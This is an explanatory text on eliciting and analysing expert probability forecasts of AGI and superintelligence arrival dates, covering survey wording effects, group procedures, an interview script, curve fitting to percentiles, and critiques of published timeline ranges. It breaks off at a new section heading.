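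Welsh and Begg use a computer program to estimate a range from a person's comparisons. The program draws pairs of values from a very wide starting range, asks which is closer to the truth and how confident the person is, then removes values that conflict with the answers. In four experiments it produced much less overconfident ranges than the eight direct methods they compared it with. It would need changes before anyone could use it for speculative technologies, because somebody has to choose the latest year in the starting range, and if the technology never arrives, neither year in a pair is closer to the truth.

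### Supplying the probability or the year

A fixed-probability question asks by what year the chance will reach 50%, and a fixed-year question asks what the chance is by, say, 2050. Both ask for points on the same cumulative curve, so a forecaster's answers should be consistent, but in practice they often are not.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports AI Impacts' first survey, which 352 machine-learning researchers answered in 2016. After adjustment for gender, citations, seniority and region, people who answered fixed-probability questions put the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers about 29% fewer years away than those given the other wording (a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the years, p = 0.044). The margin of error was wide, from almost no difference to about half as many years.

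Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019. They had usable forecasts from 289 researchers of when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. One version of the question gave probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other gave dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The fixed-probability version produced timelines 57% shorter, a difference that would turn a median 40 years away into one about 17 years away.

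In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which assigned the wordings at random, Grace and colleagues got a median forecast of 2040 from fixed-probability questions and 2057 from fixed-year questions. They combined the two with equal weight to get the published median of 2047. The 17-year gap between the wordings was larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The difference in wording doesn't explain that shift, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys both used both wordings.

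In the survey on subjective experience, by contrast, the median dates under the two wordings did not differ significantly after Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers (p = 0.882). Researchers who answered fixed-probability questions gave median years of 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the three percentiles. Those who answered fixed-year questions gave a median chance of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. On a straight line from 10% in 2030 to 50% in 2050, the first group's chance by 2034 would be 18%, so the fixed-year answers seem to be higher for the near date and lower for the distant one, though medians of separate questions allow only a rough comparison. One null result for an unusual event does not outweigh the other three surveys, but it means nobody can correct for wording by multiplying every timeline by the same factor.

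The differences have several plausible causes, which these surveys were not designed to separate. The years in a fixed-year question can act as anchors, since "50 years from now" suggests that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait. People who are unsure may also avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, which would make the curve too flat, as the answers about subjective experience seem to be. Fixed-probability questions have the opposite problem, because a forecaster may start from the year she would expect if things go to plan, add too little for delays, and forget about "never" unless someone reminds her. Since either set of answers could be distorted, the size of the gap doesn't show which to believe.

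Nobody has shown which wording is more accurate for forecasts of AGI, and nobody can until such events start to happen. Evidence from other quantities is mixed. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas and colleagues (2008) compared questions that gave a value of the unknown quantity and asked for a probability with questions that gave a probability, shown on a wheel, and asked for a value. Giving the value had a slight but consistent advantage, with answers that were more accurate, more precise and more often in the right order. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

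Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They recruited 1,147 people online for a series of surveys on quantities such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the fifth at 0.58 when the questions supplied probabilities, but only at 0.26 when they supplied ranges of values. Supplying probabilities is therefore better for picking out good forecasters. This doesn't mean the forecasts themselves are more accurate, and the team scored the two formats by different rules. Some people also put their answers to the fixed-probability questions in the wrong order, as one would expect from Abbas and colleagues' result.

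An interviewer with a single forecaster should use both wordings. She asks for the three years first, talks about something else for a few minutes, and then asks for the probability by a year the forecaster hasn't mentioned. A forecaster whose median is 2040 contradicts herself if she gives 45% for 2050. The interviewer should then show her both answers and ask which she believes, not average them. People running a survey can't do that with every respondent, but they can assign the wordings at random and publish both results, because a reader who sees only a combined 2047 can't tell that the two wordings gave 2040 and 2057.

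### Asking a group

In a group discussion, forecasters can learn of evidence they had missed or discover that they are forecasting different events. They can also all end up repeating the most senior person's date. All the main group procedures therefore collect private answers first, but they differ in what happens next.

In Delphi, the experts answer separately, without meeting, then see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and answer again, for two or more rounds. The organisers then combine the final answers by a formula, often a plain average. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a form of Delphi with exactly two rounds and a discussion between them, led by a facilitator. The experts again answer individually in the second round, so anyone who was not persuaded can say so.

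The Sheffield method aims for an agreed group forecast. Four to eight experts write down their judgments privately, reveal them and explain them. They then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. O'Hagan, who helped to develop the method, does not expect the experts' own beliefs to become the same. For this last step, he has the facilitator switch to naming three values and asking what probability the observer would give to either side of each, because experts who had to agree on a median would haggle over a compromise between their own medians. The facilitator avoids any value likely to get the answer 50%, which is too easy to say without thinking. Anchoring on the named values is less of a worry by then, since the experts have already heard dozens of numbers.

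Cooke's method involves no discussion. Each expert also answers questions to which the organisers know the answers, and those who do well get more weight in the final average. Test questions that resemble the real one are hard to find, even in medicine. Grigore and colleagues mention a study in which this method would have given only two of 18 experts any weight. Finding such questions is harder still for AGI, because no comparable event has happened.

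When a group seeks agreement, junior members may defer, a confident speaker may dominate, and people with doubts may keep quiet because everyone wants to finish. The group can end up more confident than any member was alone. One warning sign is a group range narrower than the spread of the private answers, when nobody has offered a new argument that would explain it.

O'Hagan describes a workshop he led in 2014, in which five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people in Britain aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They agreed on a 20% chance that it would rise by more than 4%, although four of them had privately given at least 25%. He says that somebody questioned this and the experts had reasons for keeping the figure, but he failed to write the reasons down. A reader of the record therefore can't tell whether the group had learned something or had just become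 overconfident.

Nobody has tested whole procedures against each other in a large experiment with real experts. For speculative technologies, IDEA looks like the safest choice. The experts need to talk because they often disagree about what the event is, but they have little reason to agree on a date, and forcing them to agree would hide real differences. Whatever the procedure, the organisers should keep the private answers given before the discussion as well as those given after it.

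### A script for one forecaster

The interviewer reads out the definition of the event and its conditions, then works through these questions in order.

1. "Tell me in your own words what would count, and describe something that would come close but not count."
2. "First, some practice. When did the Suez Canal open? Give me a year by which you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that it had opened, then a 9 in 10 year, then a year that makes earlier and later equally likely." Reveal the answer, and repeat with another date if the years were out of order.
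3. "Back to our event. How could it happen soon? What could delay it for a very long time? Why might it never happen?" Write down the reasons, and do not suggest any years.
4. "How likely is it, out of 100, that it never happens?"
5. "Name a year so early that you would be astonished if it had happened by then. Now move later, until you see a 1 in 10 chance that it has happened by the end of that year."
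6. "Name a year so late that you would be astonished if it happened after that. Now move earlier, until you see a 1 in 10 chance that it comes later or never." If the answer to question 4 was 10 or more, skip this and ask for the year by which the chance reaches 3 in 4, as long as "never" was below 25.
7. "Which year makes 'by then' and 'later or never' equally likely?"
8. "An envelope contains the true date, or the word 'never'. Would you rather win £100 if it shows a date up to the end of your first year, or if you draw the one red ball from a bag of ten?" Adjust the year until she has no preference, then test the others in the same way.
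9. "Your answers mean that if it hasn't happened by your middle year, there is still a 1 in 5 chance that it won't have happened by your last year. Do you believe that?" This figure holds for 10%, 50% and 90% years, and the interviewer has to recalculate it for any others.
10. After a short break: "How likely is it to have happened by the end of this year?" Name a year between her middle and last years. If the answer doesn't fit, show her the conflict.
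11. "Which of your answers would you like to change, and why?"
12. "What could you learn in the next year that would move your middle year by five years or more?" Read the whole record back to her, and correct anything she says is wrong.

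## Turning three percentiles into a probability curve

In January 2027, a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years (by January 2030), a 50% chance within 12 (by January 2039) and a 90% chance within 48 (by January 2075). These answers fix three points on her cumulative probability curve, but someone has to draw the rest before a planner can read off her probability for other periods, such as 5 years or a century.

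Waits are easier to work with than calendar years because "2030" could mean January or December. In this example, each wait runs from January 2027 to the January of the year named. If she meant the end of each year, her waits would be 4, 13 and 49 years instead of 3, 12 and 48, which lengthens the first by a third but hardly changes the last.

### Fitting a lognormal curve

Her answers are symmetric in ratio, since 12 is four times 3 and 48 is four times 12. A lognormal curve has the same symmetry. It assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be more than four times the median as less than a quarter of it. The curve is defined by its median and by the standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ (sigma), which sets how widely the curve spreads.

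1. Take the natural logarithm of each wait: ln 3 = 1.10, ln 12 = 2.48 and ln 48 = 3.87. The two gaps are equal, at 1.386, which is ln 4.
2. Centre the bell curve on the logarithm of the median, 2.48.
3. On any bell curve, the 90% point lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle and the 10% point equally far below. So σ = 1.386 / 1.2816, or about 1.08.
4. The chance of arrival within t years is then F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 12) / 1.08), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

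For 5 years, the number in the outer brackets is −0.81, which gives about a 21% chance of arrival by then. For 100 years it is 1.96, which gives 97.5%. The mean wait is 12 × e^(σ²/2), or about 21.5 years, and the chance of arrival by then is 71%. The probability density peaks at 3.7 years, when the chance of arrival by then is 14%.

Few forecasters give answers that fit a lognormal curve this well. If she had said 60 years instead of 48, the late side would need a σ of 1.26 and the early side 1.08, so no lognormal curve would pass through all three points. An analyst who kept the median and averaged the two values of σ would change her outer answers from 3 and 60 years to 2.7 and 54. That may be acceptable, but the analyst should show her the new numbers and ask whether she agrees with them.

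### The gamma curves in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts uses a different curve, the gamma. Grace and colleagues fitted one to each respondent's three points in the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues kept the method in the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came out in October 2025. A gamma curve also has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density at a wait of t years is

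f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. If k is a whole number, this describes the total wait for k breakthroughs that have to come one after another, each with the same constant chance per year. The mean wait is k × θ.

To fit the curve, a computer looks for the k and θ that make the squared errors as small as possible. For the example forecaster, it would minimise

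(F(3) − 0.1)² + (F(12) − 0.5)² + (F(48) − 0.9)²

The best fit has a shape of about 1.1 and a scale of about 16.4 years. It puts 13% on arrival within 3 years, 47% within 12 and a little over 93% within 48, so it matches none of her three answers. For example, she gave a 10% chance of waiting more than 48 years, but the curve puts it at about 7%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and found much worse fits. A gamma curve can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. When the fit was poor, the curve tended to match two points and miss the third by a wide margin, and the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

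Squared error permits this because it treats a gap of ten percentage points the same everywhere. Moving someone from 90% to nearly 100% costs no more than moving her from 50% to 60%, though the first change removes almost all of her doubt. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

−Σ (p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q))

Here p is the probability the respondent stated and q is the one on the fitted curve. With p fixed, the loss grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so it penalizes a bad fit at an outer point more heavily. He also fitted flexible curves of his own design, which pass through all three points exactly.

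Changing the loss or the family of curves hardly changed the combined forecast, even though squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He says he does not fully understand why, though most of the individual fits were acceptable. So the survey's median of 2047 for machines that can do every task does not depend on the gamma curve. Individual fits can still be poor, so the raw answers are a better guide to what one respondent thinks about the year 2150.

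### What the three points leave open

Several quite different curves are compatible with the forecaster's three percentiles. One is the log-logistic, F(t) = 1 / (1 + (12/t)^1.585), which passes through all three points exactly. It resembles the lognormal but has heavier tails.

Another approach joins the points with straight lines, which spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, a guide to Cooke's method of weighting experts, prefer this to a named family of curves because a named family adds information that the expert did not give and might not agree with. The analyst has to choose where the lines start and stop, usually by extending the range of the answers by 10% at each end. (Experts in Cooke's method normally give 5th and 95th percentiles, but the construction works the same way with the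 10th and 90th.) Her answers span 45 years, so the line would run 4.5 years past her 90% point and reach 100% after 52.5 years. It would also begin a year and a half before the interview, so the analyst has to cut it off at zero.

| Curve | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 24 years | Within 100 years | Wait for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1.1% | 21% | 74% | 97.5% | 149 years |
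| Log-logistic | 1.9% | 20% | 75% | 96.6% | 218 years |
| Straight lines | 3.3% | 19% | 63% | 100% | 52 years |
| Gamma (approximate fit) | 4.2% | 22% | 73% | 99.7% | 80 years |

The curves nearly agree about the next 5 years. At 24 years, which is double her second answer and half her third, straight lines give 63% and the other curves about 74%. Her answers leave a 10% probability beyond 48 years but don't show how it is spread, so the 99% wait ranges from 52 to 218 years depending on the curve. Even with no new answers from her, the straight-line estimate would rise from 52 to 68 years if the analyst extended the range by 50% instead of 10%.

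The three answers constrain the early end of the curve just as loosely, and the early end may matter more. Suppose a government should take some precaution if the chance of AGI within a year is above 2%. The chance is above 2% on two of these curves and below it on the other two, though all of them fit the same three answers. Unless somebody asked the forecaster directly, a statement that she "puts 1% on arrival by such a date" mostly reflects the analyst's choice of curve.

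The obvious remedy is to ask her a fixed-year question about the date that matters for the decision. Her answer would be shaky, since people handle extreme probabilities badly, but it would at least be her own judgment. If she says there is an 8% chance that AGI still won't exist after 100 years, all four curves misrepresent her beliefs, probably because she thinks it may never arrive.

### Leaving room for "never"

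Every curve in the table eventually reaches 100%, so each assumes that AGI is certain to arrive. If she puts a probability n on "never", her overall curve is

P(arrival within t years) = (1 − n) × F(t)

where F is the curve for the futures in which the event does happen. Suppose her three answers described only those futures, and that she gives "never" 15%. Her lognormal curve then has to shrink to 85% of its height everywhere. To find the overall median, the analyst looks for the wait at which the original curve reaches 0.50 / 0.85, or 58.8%. That is about 15 years, so the median moves from 2039 to 2042.

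The early end hardly moves, from 3 years to 3.3. But the overall curve passes 75% after 43 years and then slowly approaches 85%, so it has no 90% year. Writing either "2075" or "after 2100" in the 90% column would be an error.

However, her 90% may already allow for "never", because the interview script asked for the year after which there is a 1 in 10 chance that the event "comes later or never". If so, multiplying by 0.85 would count the doubt twice. Her answers would also be inconsistent, because a 15% chance of "never" is more than the remaining 10%.

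Under that reading, she could give "never" 5%, which leaves 5% for arrival after 2075. The analyst divides her original percentages by 0.95 to get 10.5%, 52.6% and 94.7%, the probabilities for each date if AGI does arrive. The analyst then fits a curve to those points and multiplies it by 0.95. A lognormal curve no longer passes through all three points exactly, so the analyst again has to compromise or choose another family. If she gave "never" the full 10%, nothing would be left for arrival after 2075, and the interviewer should ask whether she thinks AGI must arrive by then or not at all.

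Surveys rarely sort this out for each person. In the 2023 survey, some people typed "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years, and Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100,000,000 years. They report that the exact size of that number made no difference to their analysis, but the method can still erase a respondent's doubt. Take a respondent who gives 10 years for 10%, 30 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. A gamma curve can match the first two points exactly and miss the third by 10 percentage points, a squared error of only 0.01. No gamma curve that fits the third point comes close to the other two. The fitted curve therefore passes 99% in less than 120 years, although the respondent said the probability would never reach 90%.

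The large number used for "never" raises the raw averages. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the mean answer to the 90% question for machines that can do every task was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. About one "never" in 220 answers is enough to produce a mean that high.

### When the published median is conditional

The same arithmetic applies to the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which a standing panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI would count as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agreed that such a system existed.

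The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. Experts also estimated when it would happen, assuming it did happen before 2100, and their median answers were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the experts' result in a heading as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, and only the text below gives the condition. But 2050 is the midpoint of the futures in which AGI arrives this century. The other 20% contains arrival after 2100 as well as "never", and none of it can count towards 2050. For any year up to 2100,

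P(by that year) = P(before 2100) × P(by that year, given before 2100)

| By | Given agreed AGI before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median must be later than 2050, because the overall chance by then is only 40%. It falls where the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80), which is about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The overall 90% year is after 2100, if it exists at all. The Institute's conditional median of 2050 is three years later than AI Impacts' 2047, but its overall median is about ten years later. Even the ten-year difference is a rough comparison, because AI Impacts' respondents assumed that science would continue undisrupted and had a different event in mind.

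Another reason the 2057 figure is approximate is that it multiplies the panel's median answers to two questions, and these medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 30% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 24% and 85.5%, with a median of 25%. If the second set of answers had come in the order 30%, 90% and 50%, both medians would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 47.5%.

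The product is exactly right if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, with those more confident that AGI will come also expecting it sooner. Real experts probably tend to follow this pattern, since someone who thinks AGI is close has little reason to doubt that it will arrive by 2100. The true figure for 2050 may therefore be near 40%, but checking this requires the individual answers. An organiser who has them should multiply each person's two answers, then take the median of the products.

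### A benchmark: the same chance every year

Some forecasters think in yearly chances. One might say that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. This is the annual hazard, h. If it stays constant, the chance of arrival within t years is very nearly 1 − e^(−ht), and solving for t gives the wait for any probability p:

t = −ln(1 − p) / h

The waits for 10%, 50% and 90% are therefore 0.105/h, 0.693/h and 2.303/h. At a hazard of 5%, they are about 2, 14 and 46 years. At 2%, they are about 5, 35 and 115 years. (The formula treats the hazard as acting continuously. Multiplying year by year, with a 95% chance of no arrival in each, gives a median of 13.5 years instead of 13.9, and the gap shrinks for smaller hazards.)

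If a forecaster believes the hazard is constant, their 90% wait should be about 22 times as long as their 10% wait, whatever the hazard is, because it cancels out when one wait is divided by the other. This makes 22 a useful benchmark for a range that looks very wide. Someone who knows the yearly chance exactly and expects it never to change could have an 80% range of 2 to 46 years, so a range that wide isn't necessarily a refusal to answer.

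The example forecaster's ratio is 48/3, or 16, so her range is somewhat narrower than the benchmark. With a constant hazard, the median is 6.6 times the 10% wait, and the 90% wait is 3.3 times the median. Both of her ratios are 4, so her range is tighter than the benchmark on the early side and looser on the late side.

An interviewer can also turn her three answers into yearly chances without fitting a curve. The chance of no arrival falls from 100% to 90% over the first 3 years, which implies a hazard (the yearly chance of arrival if AGI has not yet come) of 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.5%. It then falls from 90% to 50% over 9 years, a hazard of 6.3%, and from 50% to 10% over 36 years, a hazard of 4.4%. So she thinks the yearly chance is lowest at first, highest in the 2030s, and lower again after 2039 if AGI has still not arrived. The interviewer can read these three rates back to her, and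 she may find them easier to judge than the percentiles.

The median answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey followed a different pattern. When the question supplied the probabilities, the medians for machines that can do every task were 5, 20 and 50 years, according to Adamczewski's tabulation. The ratio is 10, less than half the benchmark. The yearly chance is about 2% for the first 5 years, 4% for the next 15 and 5% for the 30 after that. Taken at face value, these medians imply that the chance of success in the following year rises, or at least does not fall, with each year without success. That fits the view of someone who expects steady progress towards a goal of known difficulty, but not of someone who would conclude after twenty years of failure that the goal is harder than it looked.

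## What the spread reveals about one forecaster and about a group

Five people each give 2030, 2040 and 2080 as their 10%, 50% and 90% years for the same technology, but they have different reasons.

The engineer expects more computing power and better algorithms to produce the technology, but she doesn't know how much of either it will take. The cognitive scientist gives even odds to two theories: either today's methods are enough and the technology arrives by the mid-2030s, or they lack something basic and it takes until late in the century. The historian thinks the date depends on chance events, such as a war that destroys chip factories or a student's lucky idea. The lawyer isn't sure what the question means, and would say about 2033 if a laboratory demonstration counts and about 2070 if it doesn't. The consultant privately expects the technology between 2034 and 2055, but he widened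 his range at both ends because he has read that experts are overconfident.

A planner who sees only the three numbers can't tell whether it is worth waiting for better information. Research will probably narrow the engineer's range a little each year, and one good experiment might settle the scientist's question. More study won't narrow the historian's range much. The lawyer needs a better question, and the consultant has a narrower range but hasn't shared it.

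### Questions that separate the reasons

Asking for one more point on the curve can help distinguish the scientist from the others. A smooth curve through the engineer's three answers gives about a 29% chance that the technology arrives between 2035 and 2045. The scientist might give only 5%, because one of his theories has it arriving before then and the other has it arriving much later. But the engineer, the historian and the consultant could still all give the same answer. To distinguish them, the interviewer has to ask what would change their ranges.

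| Source of the spread | Follow-up question | Answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown difficulty | "Suppose you knew exactly how much computing power it takes. What would your three years be?" | A much narrower range |
| Rival theories | "Which one discovery would move your middle year most? Give me three years for each way it could turn out." | Two ranges that barely overlap |
| Chance events | "Suppose you knew everything anyone could know today. What would your three years be?" | Nearly the same range |
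| Vague question | "Here are two borderline cases. Does each one count?" | Hesitation, or a date that depends on the ruling |
| Caution | "What would you say if nobody would ever see your answer?" | A narrower range |

Most forecasters will have several of these reasons at once. The interviewer should clear up vagueness first, because it distorts the answers to everything else and she can remove it on the spot.

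Caution is harder to judge, because a forecaster who widens his range may be afraid of looking foolish or may sensibly be allowing for mistakes in his own reasoning. His past revisions help to show which. The AI Futures Project has published how its forecasters' medians for AGI have moved. Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, though the 2070 figure was reconstructed later from his 30% chance for 2040. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by January 2026. A forecaster whose median has moved almost thirty years in four has good reason to leave room for further changes.

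The interviewer can also ask how another year of evidence would change the range. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether the data from 2026 should reduce its uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. The project replied that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen. If the technology came to look further off, the remaining probability would spread over more years. Computing power and staff would also grow more slowly in those later years, which would widen the range further. So a wider range after a year of disappointing progress isn't a sign that the forecaster is confused.

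### Why the late side is so long

In all five ranges, the median falls 10 years after the 10% year and 40 years before the 90% year. Any forecast of a date has more room after the median than before it, but rival theories can make the later part of the range much longer.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two theories. If the optimistic theory is right, the technology has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. If the pessimistic one is right, the chance is 1%. Her overall probability of arrival within t years is

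F(t) = 1 − ½e^(−0.2t) − ½e^(−0.01t)

which puts her 10% year about 1 year away, her median 11 years away and her 90% year 161 years away. Nearly all the probability in the next few years comes from the optimistic theory, and nearly all the probability after 2060 comes from the pessimistic one. Neither theory on its own gives anything like this range.

Her yearly chance also falls over time, even though it is constant within each theory, because every year without the technology is evidence against the optimistic theory. After 20 such years, she would give that theory only about a 2% chance of being right, and her overall yearly chance would have dropped from about 10% to 1.4%.

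Her 90% wait is about 150 times her 10% wait, far above the ratio of 22 that a constant yearly chance would give. A ratio that high suggests that a forecaster either doesn't know the yearly chance or expects it to fall. The interviewer has to ask which.

### Years or ratios

In January 2026, Ana gives 2028, 2030 and 2035 for some technology, and Ben gives 2045, 2070 and 2120. Her 80% range is 7 years wide and his is 75, but relative to how far away they think the technology is, they are almost equally sure of themselves. Counting to January of each year, her waits are 2, 4 and 9 years, and his are 19, 44 and 94. Her longest wait is 4.5 times her shortest, and his is 4.9 times his shortest.

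Width in years is the right measure for a plan that takes a fixed time. A government that wants to know whether an eight-year training programme will finish before the technology arrives does not need to know that Ana's range is wide for such an early median. The ratio is better for comparing how much two forecasters claim to know. Someone who expects a technology next year and someone who expects it next century will rarely be wrong by the same number of years, but they could easily both be wrong by a factor of two.

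The ratio becomes unreliable when the 10% year is very close, because a few months' difference in the wait until that year can double it. The ratio also depends on the date from which the waits are measured, so anyone who reports it needs to give that date. If 2027 ends without the technology and Ana keeps her three years, the wait until her 10% year will be zero and the ratio will have no meaning.

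### Two very wide ranges for superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of superintelligence are among the widest published for AI. According to a commenter in an online discussion of timelines, the 80% ranges from January 2026 were 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo (168 years) and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland (137 years). Kokotajlo's 90% wait is 85 to 169 times his 10% wait, and Lifland's is 47 to 70 times his, depending on whether the waits are counted to the end or the beginning of each year. All of these ratios are well above the benchmark of 22.

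AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the computer model behind the ranges. It defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model starts from the research organisation METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the longest coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. The forecasters project how this horizon will grow and guess the horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. The model then calculates how much AI research would speed up and how soon superintelligence would follow. The forecasters run the model many times, varying the quantities they are unsure about, and the spread of the resulting dates gives the range.

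The required horizon is one of the least certain of those quantities. Kokotajlo is unsure whether AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks of one month or of 100 years. The second horizon is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings longer. In his April 2026 update, he gave his earlier estimate of the doubling time as 5.5 months. At that pace, ten doublings take less than five years, so this uncertainty alone can't explain a range of more than a century.

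So the late tail has to come from slower progress. In the model, growth in computing power and research staff can slow as companies run up against limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. If the doubling time of the horizon lengthened to five years, the same ten doublings would take 50 years. Uncertainty about difficulty therefore adds little time while progress is fast, but can add decades to the late side once progress slows.

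The forecasters also disagree with some of their readers about the shape of the trend. AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the horizon tends to take less time than the one before. It argues that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon will have no upper limit. A physicist objected in the project's comments that any AI is a finite system with a finite horizon, and that it could surpass human programmers long before the horizon reached 100 years. He pointed out that chess programs kept improving at a steady rate after they had overtaken every human player. His objection is a good reason to doubt that a superexponential trend is inevitable, but it hardly affects the late tail. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a plain exponential trend delays automated coding by five years, to 2034.

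The pace of progress after AI has automated research affects the late side far more. In some runs, superintelligence follows within months because each improvement makes the next one come faster. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available. Which happens depends largely on "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run. With Lifland's middle settings, if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so the tenth doubling after the first would take about six times as long as the first. But in 38% of his runs, the doublings got faster.

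Growth in computing power offsets some of this slowing, so progress doesn't stall in every such run. But only 43% of Lifland's runs went from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. A single model can produce dates in both the 2020s and the 2100s because small differences in its settings determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### How much of the range is judgment

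Both forecasters adjust what the model produces. Lifland moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He also added 23 years to the late side of his forecast by moving the 90% year from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had.

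Lifland's allowance can also make the dates earlier. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, AI Futures Project puts his median a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thinks the model makes the final stages too slow because it leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median for AGI but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, where AGI again means matching top experts. This is hard to reconcile with a 90% year of 2195 for superintelligence. Of the 10 percentage points left after 2195, at most 6 can come from futures with no AGI by 2050. The other 4 or more would have to come from futures in which AI matches top experts by 2050 but takes at least another 145 years to become superintelligent.

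Kokotajlo might believe this, since the model allows progress to fizzle out. But in December 2025 he said he would shift some probability from the model's slow takeoffs to its fast ones, so the 2195 figure may well be the model's raw output rather than his own view. The commenter who reported the range didn't say which it was, so quoting it as his view may misrepresent him.

The years 2195 and 2165 are also much less precise than they look. Suppose that by the late 22nd century superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already. A forecaster who then lowers the probability of arrival by the 90% year by one percentage point moves that year almost ten years later. The 30 years between the two forecasters' 90% years could come from a difference of only three or four percentage points in that probability. The model's builders say they would not confidently extend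 METR's trend for even thirty years. The late ends of these ranges are good evidence that both forecasters take a very long delay seriously, but not that either has worked out when it would end.

Evidence can change a spread without moving the median much, so a reader who follows only the median can miss the change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the model, reports only slightly earlier dates, but its forecasters felt somewhat more confident because both the model and their evidence had improved.

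### A narrow range that drew questions

Forecasters rarely have to defend a wide range in public, but people who know the subject may question a narrow one. An online essay on competition in space gave 20 to 60 years for building a Dyson swarm, and Kokotajlo questioned that range.

The author called this "quite a large range" and admitted that the essay hadn't justified it. The range came mainly from a model the author adapted from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, which arrived at about 36 years. The author had tried asteroids instead of Mercury as raw material, accounted for refining it and varied how long each solar collector takes to build.

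Kokotajlo asked about the growth rate. Mercury has a mass of roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a starting colony of 10⁹ kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to use it all, which takes between 46 and 47 doublings. If the colony doubled every month, this would take about four years, far below the bottom of the author's range. Kokotajlo noted that he was ignoring limits such as getting rid of waste heat.

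The number of doublings is nearly fixed, so the construction time is nearly proportional to the doubling time. From the same starting colony, 20 to 60 years corresponds to doubling times of about 5 to 15 months. The author replied that the five years the 2013 paper allows for each collector is extremely conservative, and that with advanced robots it might be days or weeks. The author's longest time is only three times the shortest, but someone who takes weeks seriously and also regards a year as possible should give a range that spans at least a factor of ten.

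The author did not extend the range so far down because a shortage of some rare material, rather than the robots' speed, might limit construction. The material could be argon for the engines or something the onboard computers need. That may be right, but it replaces one unknown with another, which hardly justifies a narrow range. The author also withheld the model for fear of helping someone to misuse it, though Kokotajlo saw no danger in sharing it. Without the model, nobody else could check which assumptions the range depended on. The author described the figures as the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a fair amount of time on the subject.

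The author's reply also gave no probability for the range, so a reader can't tell whether 20 to 60 years is an 80% range, the middle 50% or the results of a few runs of the model. More research wouldn't fix this. The range is also measured from the start of construction, so someone who wants a date has to add the uncertainty about when construction begins.

### Many people's medians

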